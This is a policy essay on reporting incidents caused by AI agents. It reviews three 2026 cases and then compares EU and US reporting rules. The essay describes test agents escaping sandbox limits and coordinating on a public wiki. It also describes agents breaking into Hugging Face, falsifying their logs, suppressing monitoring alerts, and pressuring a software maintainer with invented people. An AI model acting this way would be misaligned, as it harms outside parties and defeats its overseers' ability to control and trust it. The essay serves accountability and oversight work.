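Organizations can learn from another organization's AI agent incident only if somebody explains why the agent acted as it did. Between May and July 2026, AI agents acted against outsiders without permission in three well-documented cases. All three seem to have happened during testing by specialists, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary business would report. They are still useful because outsiders examined two of them and the operator described the third in detail.

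### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its models on a set of security problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents, and it intended to keep them from freely accessing the internet or contacting each other. They got around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

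The victim, Hugging Face, disclosed the attack first. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about its internal systems, and told the public on 21 July. On 24 July Fortune (2026) noted that neither company had given the exact date of the attack.

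OpenAI went public one day after it learned what its agents had done, which would satisfy any deadline that runs from discovery. But it had missed several earlier warnings, which it described in a technical report on 26 August. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They shut it down and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some of these warnings could have led it to respond earlier.

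OpenAI's explanation of the cause is much fuller than a typical breach notice's. The company points to a combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents that diverted them from their tasks. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar shortcuts, some of which had become more common as training went on.

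OpenAI described its immediate response specifically. It stopped the test, began rebuilding the affected systems, and on 25 July halted all training and use of the research model responsible for most of the activity. Its plans are harder to check. The "Changes made" section lists several tools that OpenAI "is developing" but gives no completion dates. OpenAI also set a measurable goal of alerting staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity, but outsiders cannot see whether it meets that goal.

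### What outside investigators added

OpenAI invited two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was published on the same day as OpenAI's report, which the three investigators had not seen beforehand. They estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

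Wijk and colleagues' most important disagreement with OpenAI is about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents cheated by looking for the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. They attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got each answer. A company that accepted OpenAI's explanation might respond by hiding the answers better, which would have done little to prevent this attack.

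Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report left out the instructions its staff had written for the agents. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, did describe them, and said they made it clear that the agents should solve each problem only in the intended way. To judge OpenAI's role as operator, readers need to know whether the agents ignored a clear limit or never received one.

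Hugging Face could not have found out alone whether the agents considered the attack wrong. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on Hugging Face's detailed post-mortem and suggested that the agents may not have considered their work cheating. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical but joined it anyway.

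OpenAI limited the investigators to dates it set and seven questions it agreed to. The questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well it had investigated and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigators therefore examined much of the cause but none of the remediation. OpenAI's own report remains the main source on the warnings the company missed in June and early July.

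OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions, but admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. David Krueger, an AI researcher interviewed in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), thinks the problem is structural because outside investigators depend on the company's goodwill for access.

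More time helped the investigators. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, during which they saw a selection of about 285 agent transcripts. They returned twice, received about 1,300 transcripts in all, and substantially revised their report. They did not learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was the name of an agent.

### What California's lawsuit added

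After opening an investigation and serving a subpoena, California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the public knew of about a third at most. The figures are allegations and depend on what counts as losing control, but readers of OpenAI's public reports could not have calculated that fraction.

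California's attorney general described the attack as "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

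The complaint uses some of OpenAI's voluntary disclosures against it. Boone reports that these include an October announcement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Lawyers may therefore advise companies to publish less. This is one reason not to rely on voluntary reports, and perhaps also to let companies give some details to a regulator in confidence.

### The public wiki

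From mid-May, agents that seem to have been OpenAI's used DseWiki, a little-used German programming website that anyone can edit, to exchange test answers and ways to avoid restrictions. The primary account comes from the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, and Reuters first reported the story in early September. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) gives the researchers' count as 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks, while Nolan gives more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months.

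The researchers had no access to OpenAI's logs, so they inferred who was responsible. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity also stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, which the researchers took as a sign that OpenAI employees had found the agents and shut them down. This evidence was reasonable but indirect, and OpenAI later confirmed the incident.

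Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about the "wiki incident" for weeks but kept quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face breach (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff. Its first public statement did not say what it had known or when. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*), and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

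A similar incident may not need its own 37-page report, but the public still needs to know that it happened. A single incident may be bad luck, but ten with the same cause suggest that a fix has failed or has not reached every system. The website's volunteers also needed this information for practical reasons. They began deleting the agents' pages in June, and one agent responded by directing the others to a backup page.

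The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of the members says OpenAI refused to answer.

OpenAI promised to publish within weeks a framework for reporting such behaviour. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared on 16 September with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Anyone could check that OpenAI had kept its promise because it had specified a public document and a rough date.

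### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was the operator in the third case. In late July it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models from different developers. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, so the incident was mainly a near miss.

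The institute itself detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It published its account in August without prompting from a journalist, unlike OpenAI in the wiki case.

The institute also acknowledged its own part in what happened. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and said it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Its staff had also made mistakes in writing some of the tasks, so the tasks appeared to the agent to have no permitted solution. The institute did not treat this error as the whole cause, because in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed.

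The institute worked with GitHub, the website that hosts the software project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. It promised to tighten limits on internet access, monitor tests as they run, and check that every task has a permitted solution, but it gave no dates. It also said it planned an independent review by METR.

In its August account, the institute could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. The evidence was mixed, and the analysis was continuing. Anthropic left this incident out of its review of similar ones and said it planned to assess the transcripts separately. An early report may have to leave such questions open, so a reporting rule should require companies to update their account of the root cause as they learn more.

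### The accounts compared

| | Hugging Face | Public wiki | UK institute's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to disclose | The victim | Outside researchers and Reuters | The operator |
| Operator's first public statement | 8 days after the attack ended | Roughly 2 months after the activity stopped | Within weeks |
| Root cause | Detailed, but disputed on motive | Only a general label in the first statement | Several causes, with doubts stated |
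| Operator role | Missed warnings admitted, instructions omitted | Not explained in the first statement | Own choices and errors admitted |
| Remediation | Detailed | Not explained in the first statement | Detailed |
| Future commitments | Many, mostly undated | Reporting framework within weeks, kept | Three main changes, undated |
| Later additions | Motive, instructions, alleged number of other incidents | Further affected websites | Reviews by METR and Anthropic planned |

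The two organisations that published full accounts explained the root cause better than they explained their commitments. This may be because both employ researchers who study why models misbehave. An ordinary operator, such as a wholesaler, has no such researchers and would probably find it easier to say what it had allowed the agent to do than why the agent acted as it did.

### Finding and notifying the people affected

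A company that loses its customer database can usually work out whom to notify from the names in it. OpenAI had no such list, because its agents had attacked a company that was not its customer, and it needed Hugging Face's help to confirm the connection. Hugging Face could then establish that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, Xinhua reports. In the institute's case, GitHub knew which users the agent had contacted.

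Research on the wording of breach notices therefore applies only to cases like the clinic's, where the operator knows whose information the agent exposed. The finding that reports to regulators and credit agencies were associated with less identity theft is more relevant. Kesari suggested that such bodies might be better at reaching victims, and GitHub had a similar role here. But the size of the fall in reported identity theft is no guide to how many attacks by agents a report would prevent.

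Customers will probably exert even less pressure than they did after data breaches. DseWiki's moderators, for example, had never needed an OpenAI subscription, so they could not punish the company by cancelling one.

The breach evidence on delay applies well to agent incidents. Bisogni found that companies took months to notice a hack, and in two of the three agent cases outsiders knew before the operator said anything. These cases are a further reason for a report to include when the incident was discovered and by whom. Without those details, OpenAI's one-day delay after 20 July would look better than it was.

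### When one cause affects many operators

A single model may run at thousands of companies, so an incident at one may be a warning to all the others. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers kept finding more affected sites after the wiki story, and Fortune (2026) soon reported 12 more. Anthropic found four incidents in security tests that the same outside partner had built. Its staff had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet.

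Breaches can spread in the same way, as they did through the flaw in MOVEit. MOVEit's maker could release a corrected version, but an AI developer may have to retrain a model and then test whether its behaviour has changed. The operator's configuration also affects how a model behaves. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software it gives to customers.

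Some causes are common to more than one developer's agents. OpenAI and the UK institute both concluded that very hard or impossible tasks had contributed to incidents, although most of the institute's cases involved an Anthropic model. An operator who reads both accounts might let an agent stop and report that it cannot finish a task. This strengthens the case for sharing root causes with other companies, for which the evidence from data breaches is limited. But the argument rests on a few cases, and nobody has measured whether operators who read such reports have fewer incidents.

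### How far the logs can be trusted

An operator, unlike a company whose data was stolen, may have a record of every step its agent took, and sometimes of the agent's written reasoning. If it kept those logs, it has less excuse for finding no evidence of harm.

An agent may tamper with its own record. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of tampering in at least 96 of their roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents seemed to be trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. The investigators found only small, obvious falsified entries but could not rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing.

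The logs were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They caught it making errors and acknowledged that it might have misled them on purpose, though they found no specific case of this.

A report that cites logs should state which ones the operator kept, what is missing and how the logs were checked. The breach studies did not test this item. An ordinary business will probably have fewer records than OpenAI, and its supplier may hold the most important ones.

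### Why the effect of a reporting rule will be hard to measure

Only a few companies develop the most capable agents, and each sells the same models everywhere. If one state's rule led a developer to change its training, customers in every other state would benefit too, so comparing states would be an even weaker way to measure the rule's effect than it was for breach laws.

Comparing developers is not much better. Suppose a rule applied to one of six developers, and that developer then had the largest fall in incidents. In a simple version of Kesari's placebo test, a researcher would ask how often this would happen if the rule did nothing and each developer was equally likely to come first:

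1 ÷ 6 ≈ 17 percent

So even the most favourable result possible would be weak evidence. With one state among 50, the figure would be 2 percent.

The public records are also unreliable. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise reported incidents, and two of its entries give the wrong date for the 2026 wiki incident. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) says that it began in May 2023, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts it in spring 2024. A researcher who used these entries without checking them would count one incident from 2026 as two incidents in earlier years.

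METR has called on companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the root causes of the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers, according to The Decoder. Such logs would give researchers many more cases to study, including near misses. But incident counts would be hard to interpret for the same reason breach counts were, because companies that look harder for incidents find more of them.

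Operators are a more promising group to study because there are so many of them. A regulator could ask a random half to file a longer report that includes the root cause, then compare how often the same failure recurs in each half. A developer's fix for all operators would spoil the comparison, and no regulator should want to prevent one, so the experiment would work best for failures that each operator has to fix itself, such as the wholesaler's missing approval step.

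## What AI reporting rules and proposed forms ask for

In July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. The European and American rules apply either to a list of sensitive uses or to the developers of the most capable models, and most set the reporting threshold at severe harm. None of these rules would require the wholesaler to report that its agent paid $40,000 to a fraudster. The clinic whose agent emailed a patient's history to a stranger would probably have to report it, but under medical privacy and data breach laws.

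### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act calls a company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name the provider, and a company that uses one the deployer. These are roughly the developer and the operator. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the developer of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

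- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The developer must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an unlawful practice that harms people in several countries. A developer that needs more time can send an incomplete report first and a complete one later.

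Article 73 has more detail on what the developer must do after reporting than on what the report must contain. The developer must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats software updates, changes to log files and the disabling of monitoring tools as possible alterations of this kind. This requirement protects evidence about the root cause. The first thing a company wants to do after an incident is change the settings, but the requirement need not delay it long, because it only has to inform the authorities, not wait for permission.

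The guidance comes with a draft form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). It has separate boxes for the date of the incident, the date and time of detection, and the date the company realised it had to report. Most of the breach letters that Bisogni studied lacked the date of the incident, the date of detection, or both. The form also has options for initial, follow-up and final reports. The consultancy RSM advises companies to be ready to supply a root-cause analysis.

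Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the article unchanged but postponed the parts of the Act that determine which systems are high-risk. Those parts will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. They also contain the operator's duties to keep logs and to tell the developer about a serious incident. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the postponed parts were originally due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

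The Commission was supposed to issue its guidance by August 2025. It published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission seems not to have published one, so the details of the draft may still change.

Some of those details would exclude many agent incidents. The draft counts harm to property as serious if the damage stops the owner from using the property for its purpose, with repair costs or lost value above 5 percent of the purchase price. That test fits a broken machine better than a stolen payment. The draft covers interference with fundamental rights only if it is large-scale and significant.

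The draft also excludes incidents that result from wrong or unexpected use by the system's users. Suppose a recruitment agency lets an AI agent reject applicants without review, and the agent discards everyone over 50. The developer might argue that nobody should have used the agent this way. To judge that argument, the authorities need to know what the agency permitted and what the developer's instructions allowed. Under the current draft, the developer could decide that the agency was at fault and never send the report that would give them this information.

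The company that would have to report makes the judgment itself, as with the risk-of-harm exemption in breach laws. AI reporting rules could easily add New Jersey's requirement to keep a written record of the decision, though nobody has tested its effect.

### Developers of general-purpose models

A different rule covers the most capable general-purpose models, which can run agents for almost any purpose. Article 55 of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires their developers to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" without undue delay. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it.

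The code of practice that accompanies Article 55 is voluntary, but companies can demonstrate compliance by following it. Its ninth commitment sets the most demanding reporting requirements of any of these rules. A developer that signs the code agrees to report an incident's start and end dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model involved, and what it has done or plans to do in response. It also agrees to provide a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed.

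The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission also said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. That may reassure a company's lawyers somewhat, but an American attorney general could still use the facts in a lawsuit.

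OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under EU law but that future ones may not be. The Commission still had to request more information from OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response.

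Those are basic facts, so the request may mean that the companies' reports were incomplete or that some incidents never met the threshold. Either way, the AI Office made up for some of what the reports lacked by using its power to ask questions. The breach evidence also did not rule out that reports to regulators help mainly because a regulator can follow them up.

### The state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Both require developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report "critical safety incidents". The two laws and Illinois's SB 315 define that term identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the definition arguably does not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

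The definition has four categories, and three of them require actual harm. One of those three requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth category doesn't require harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the model does so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

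When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide anything. The tampering that Wijk and colleagues later found strengthens the case that the agents used deception, but it doesn't settle whether the attack showed a higher risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. Outsiders learned about the tampering only after a long investigation, which illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main criticism that a law requiring a report only when there is proof of deception depends on facts the report is supposed to reveal.

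A company that has to report under SB 53 need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain words, and whether it was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena list questions a reader would still have about the Hugging Face attack, most of them about the operator's role. The questions include how secure the test environment was, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether similar incidents had happened before, and what would have to change before testing resumed.

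They propose different levels of detail for different events. A brief report takes a company little effort, so a law could require one for any event that reveals a surprising capability or a failed safeguard, and require the longer form only for the most serious cases. Companies could report less urgent incidents periodically, and anonymously or in aggregate. This is a sensible way to collect reports of near misses, but aggregation would hide the details that another operator needs to avoid the same mistake.

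### The rules side by side

In the table, "absent" means the rule doesn't list the item, although a company may volunteer it and an authority may ask for it.

| | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU, general-purpose models (Article 55 and code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Formally, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 | Yes | Yes | No, due in January 2027 |
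| Trigger | Death, other serious harm, or breach of fundamental rights law | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | Severe harm, or deception that shows a higher risk of catastrophe | Same as California |
| Who reports | Developer of the system | Developer of the model | Developer of the model | Developer of the model |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
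| Root cause | Investigation required, not listed as part of the report | Required by the code | Absent | Absent |
| Operator role | Absent | Partly, through inputs and failed safeguards | Absent, apart from internal use | Absent |
| Remediation | Corrective action required | Required | Absent | Absent |
| Follow-up | Complete report if the first was incomplete | Regular updates and a final report under the code | Optional | Not required |

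New York has the shortest deadline that applies to every reportable incident, but it requires very little in the report. The code requires far more and allows more time for most incidents. A two-stage report avoids having to choose between a fast report and a detailed one. The UK institute still had open questions weeks after its test, so a full account within 72 hours would have been partly guesswork.

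The White House accord of September 2026 consists of voluntary commitments by AI companies, so it does not legally require them to report incidents. Reuters reported in December that the deadlines set under the accord concern internal safety teams, outside auditors and internal controls.

### Proposals for a common form

Several organisations have proposed standard forms that would apply more widely than these laws. In 2024 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed a hybrid system that combines mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. Wei and Heim describe CSET's plan as a single standard that government, industry and nonprofits would all use. In 2025 CSET published a list of components drawn from reporting systems in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. The list covers the type of incident, the nature and severity of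 the harm, technical data about the system, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework in 2025 with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. Its definitions separate AI incidents, in which harm occurs, from AI hazards, in which harm could have occurred, so the framework covers near misses, which Article 73 doesn't. In its draft guidance, the Commission aims to align with the OECD's framework where possible. But two reports that meet the OECD's minimum may share little beyond the seven mandatory items, and an investigator could compare causes only if both companies had filled in the optional parts.

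Wei and Heim studied how to organise a reporting system rather than what to put in a report. They reviewed reporting in nine American industries:

- nuclear power
- aviation
- rail
- dams
- pesticides
- pharmaceuticals
- healthcare
- workplace safety
- cybersecurity

They used these and the earlier literature to derive seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make: the system's purpose, who sends and receives the reports, what type of incident they cover, whether harm must have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether the reporter can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made.

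The choice of purpose affects most of the other choices. A system can help people learn from incidents or hold companies responsible for them, and Wei and Heim found that few systems do both. An engineer is more likely to describe a mistake candidly if the reader cannot fine her employer. Wei and Heim suggest a separate system for each purpose. Massachusetts has a rough precedent in its separate rules for what companies tell the state and what they tell residents after a data breach.

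Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people, because each may know only part of what happened. In a study they cite, American aviation authorities received reports of an estimated 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most came through one central system. Staff of the air traffic organisation supplied another 7 percent of the reports and added details to a further 7 percent that others had filed. Collecting reports from several sources may be even more useful for AI agents, because the developer and the operator hold different information. Every rule in the table requires only the developer to report.

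The nine industries are a useful source of designs, but a practice may be common because it is cheap or because one agency copied it from another. Wei and Heim describe what the industries do but don't report how many accidents each feature prevented. Their case studies are therefore even weaker evidence about what an AI report should contain than California's standard breach notice, which was at least followed by a measured fall in medical identity theft.

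### What 23 experts would record

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for agents, a list of what to record when someone attacks one. Two editors compiled the list from contributions by 23 experts at universities and companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Qualcomm. The experts contributed within their own specialities and did not necessarily endorse every part.

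This is a good way to collect ideas, but the paper does not report how many experts supported each item, and nobody tried the list on a real incident. The list also comes from people who work on AI and security, not from the small businesses that would have to fill in the form.

The list has 17 elements. Some are records of what the agent did, such as its messages with the user, the text it produced while reasoning, everything it read and wrote, and the messages it exchanged with other agents. Others describe who was behind an action, such as whose permissions the agent was using and which person or agent had first asked for the task.

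Their most useful idea is to record separately what the agent could do and what it did. They apply this to its freedom to act without approval, its tools, and the set of agents working together. A company might design an agent to ask a person before each payment, yet let it run for months with approval switched off. A report that described only the design would mislead the reader. For the wholesaler, the two columns might look like this:

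| | By design | During the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to act | Could pay any invoice without approval | Paid $40,000 without approval |
| Tools | Email, supplier records, bank payments | All three, within a few minutes |
| Identity | Its own account | The finance manager's login |

The last row is invented, but it shows why the comparison helps. If the agent had been using the manager's login, the bank's limits on the agent's own account would not have applied. The by-design column also covers part of operator role, since it includes what the operator permitted but not what the operator instructed or monitored.

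Pustozerova and colleagues explain why an ordinary form misses this. An older AI system might fail on a single input, such as a misread scan. An agent takes many steps and chooses its tools as it goes, so the combination of steps and tools that caused the harm may never have occurred in testing. They want companies to decide in advance what to log, because some evidence disappears when the agent stops running. The AI Act will require companies to keep logs for at least six months, but it doesn't specify that the logs must cover tool use or changes to the agent's memory. If an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory and waits seven months to exploit it, the logs from when it was planted may already have been deleted.

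The experts worry most that the reports could themselves cause harm. Detailed logs contain trade secrets and personal data. An attacker might break into a company's agent solely to force the company to file a report that reveals confidential information. Publishing only totals would help, but a competitor could submit fake reports and subtract them from the published figures to work out what a rival had reported. An attacker who knows what the form covers could also design an attack that its fields would not capture, and a compromised agent could alter its own logs.

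Their list includes the authentication tokens the agent used, which need care for the same reason. These tokens work like temporary passwords, so a copy of one might let a reader log in. A report could identify a token by a reference number instead.

The experts suggest that standardised reports should replace free text with broad categories, so that nobody can identify a company from an unusual combination of details. This would suit public statistics but would work badly for explaining root causes. A drop-down menu for AI agents would have the same defect as the breach notices that named only "phishing". The experts' other suggestion, to vary the detail according to who reads the report, is better. They point to the EU's aviation rules, which make reporting compulsory, require identifying details to be removed, and protect the people who report.

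They leave open which of the 17 elements should be compulsory. Recording all of them would be a heavy burden for a small operator, and the developer may hold some of the records.

### Incidents with several agents or companies

Pustozerova and colleagues argue that current approaches to incident reporting don't adequately capture what happens with agents. Each part of a system may work as its maker intended while the combination causes harm. Article 73, by contrast, concerns an incident or malfunction of "an AI system" and puts the duty to report on that system's provider.

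The draft guidance counts a system as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. Suppose a company's purchasing agent proposes a payment, and two checking agents from different developers both wrongly approve it. If the payment needs both approvals, either checker could have stopped it by working properly, so each failure was a cause under this test and both developers might have to report. If the payment needs only one approval, it would still have gone through had one checker worked properly. Neither failure on its own then passes the test, and both developers could conclude that they have nothing to report.

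The Commission's draft partly addresses this. It covers indirect causes, such as a wrong analysis that leads a doctor to the wrong treatment, and it requires a developer to report when a link is reasonably likely, without waiting for proof. A broad reading of "likely" would probably cover both checkers, but each developer would still know only its own part of what happened.

The Omnibus helps when one company develops both the model and the system built on it, because that company will generally send its Article 73 reports to the AI Office. It helps less when the companies are different, because the system's developer would usually report to a national authority and the model's developer to the AI Office. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission could in principle match the two reports. This would be much easier if both reports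 carried the same reference number for the incident. The draft form has a number for the authority that receives it, but a second developer would not know that number unless somebody passed it on.

Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a break-in triggers Article 73 only if it causes harm. A developer that finds an attacker has taken control of its customers' agents has no duty to report it under that article until the harm is serious. By then it may be too late to warn the other customers.

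### What the rules leave out

The operator's role is the most common omission. The code partly covers it, because a root cause analysis must include inputs and failed safeguards, but the developer writes that analysis and may never have seen the operator's settings. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), an operator's main duty in the EU will be to alert the developer, within 24 hours under the draft guidance. None of the rules in the table requires an ordinary business to explain what it told its agent to do, what it allowed the agent to do and whether anyone was watching. For this information, the framework by Ezell and colleagues for analysing the causes of agent incidents may be a better starting point than any of the laws.

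Verifiable commitments are almost as rare. The code requires developers to report what they plan to do, but not to give a date and a test for each promise. The Omnibus comes closer, but only for companies under investigation, not for every company that reports an incident. If a company under investigation offers commitments, the AI Office can make them binding, publish the main points and fine the company for breaking them. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until the company complies.

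The rules also collect little about near misses and earlier incidents. Signatories of the code report patterns, including near misses, that may be connected to a serious incident, but the state laws and Article 73 have no equivalent requirement. A question about how many similar events occurred in the past year might have revealed, without a subpoena, the undisclosed incidents that California's attorney general alleges at OpenAI.

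The number of tasks the agent completed without trouble and a list of other operators running the same version are also missing. Without them, a regulator could not work out a failure rate or know whom to warn.

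## Root cause and operator role

After data breaches, lawyers often make sure that nobody at the company writes down the root cause. A law requiring companies to report the root cause of an incident achieves little if no such record exists.

### Why companies avoid writing down the cause

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, drew on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others, and found that an outside lawyer often takes charge after a breach and hires the technicians who investigate it. One reason is legal privilege, which lets a client keep some communications with a lawyer from opponents in a lawsuit. A related rule protects documents a company produces because it expects to be sued. If the lawyer hires the investigators, their findings may get the same protection.

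All 23 lawyers who handled breaches said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". When lawyers did want a report, they edited it closely. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want a particular server described as vulnerable. Several lawyers also kept recommendations out of reports. A company that received nine in writing and adopted three would look negligent if one of the other six could have stopped the next breach.

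Lawyers were more willing to ask for a report if the company had strong security, and less willing if the findings were very bad. The breaches other companies could learn the most from are therefore the least likely to leave a written account. The company itself may also learn less. Investigators complained that lawyers garbled technical advice when they passed it on.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews can't establish how common these practices are. They also sought out law firms that work regularly for insurers, and those firms were especially likely to discourage written reports. But the findings could explain why some breach notices omit the cause. In 2025, 70 percent of notices omitted even the method of attack.

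Companies do document causes when required to. After a breach of payment card data, the card industry's rules require a certified investigator to establish the facts and share them with the industry's standards council.

### The Capital One ruling

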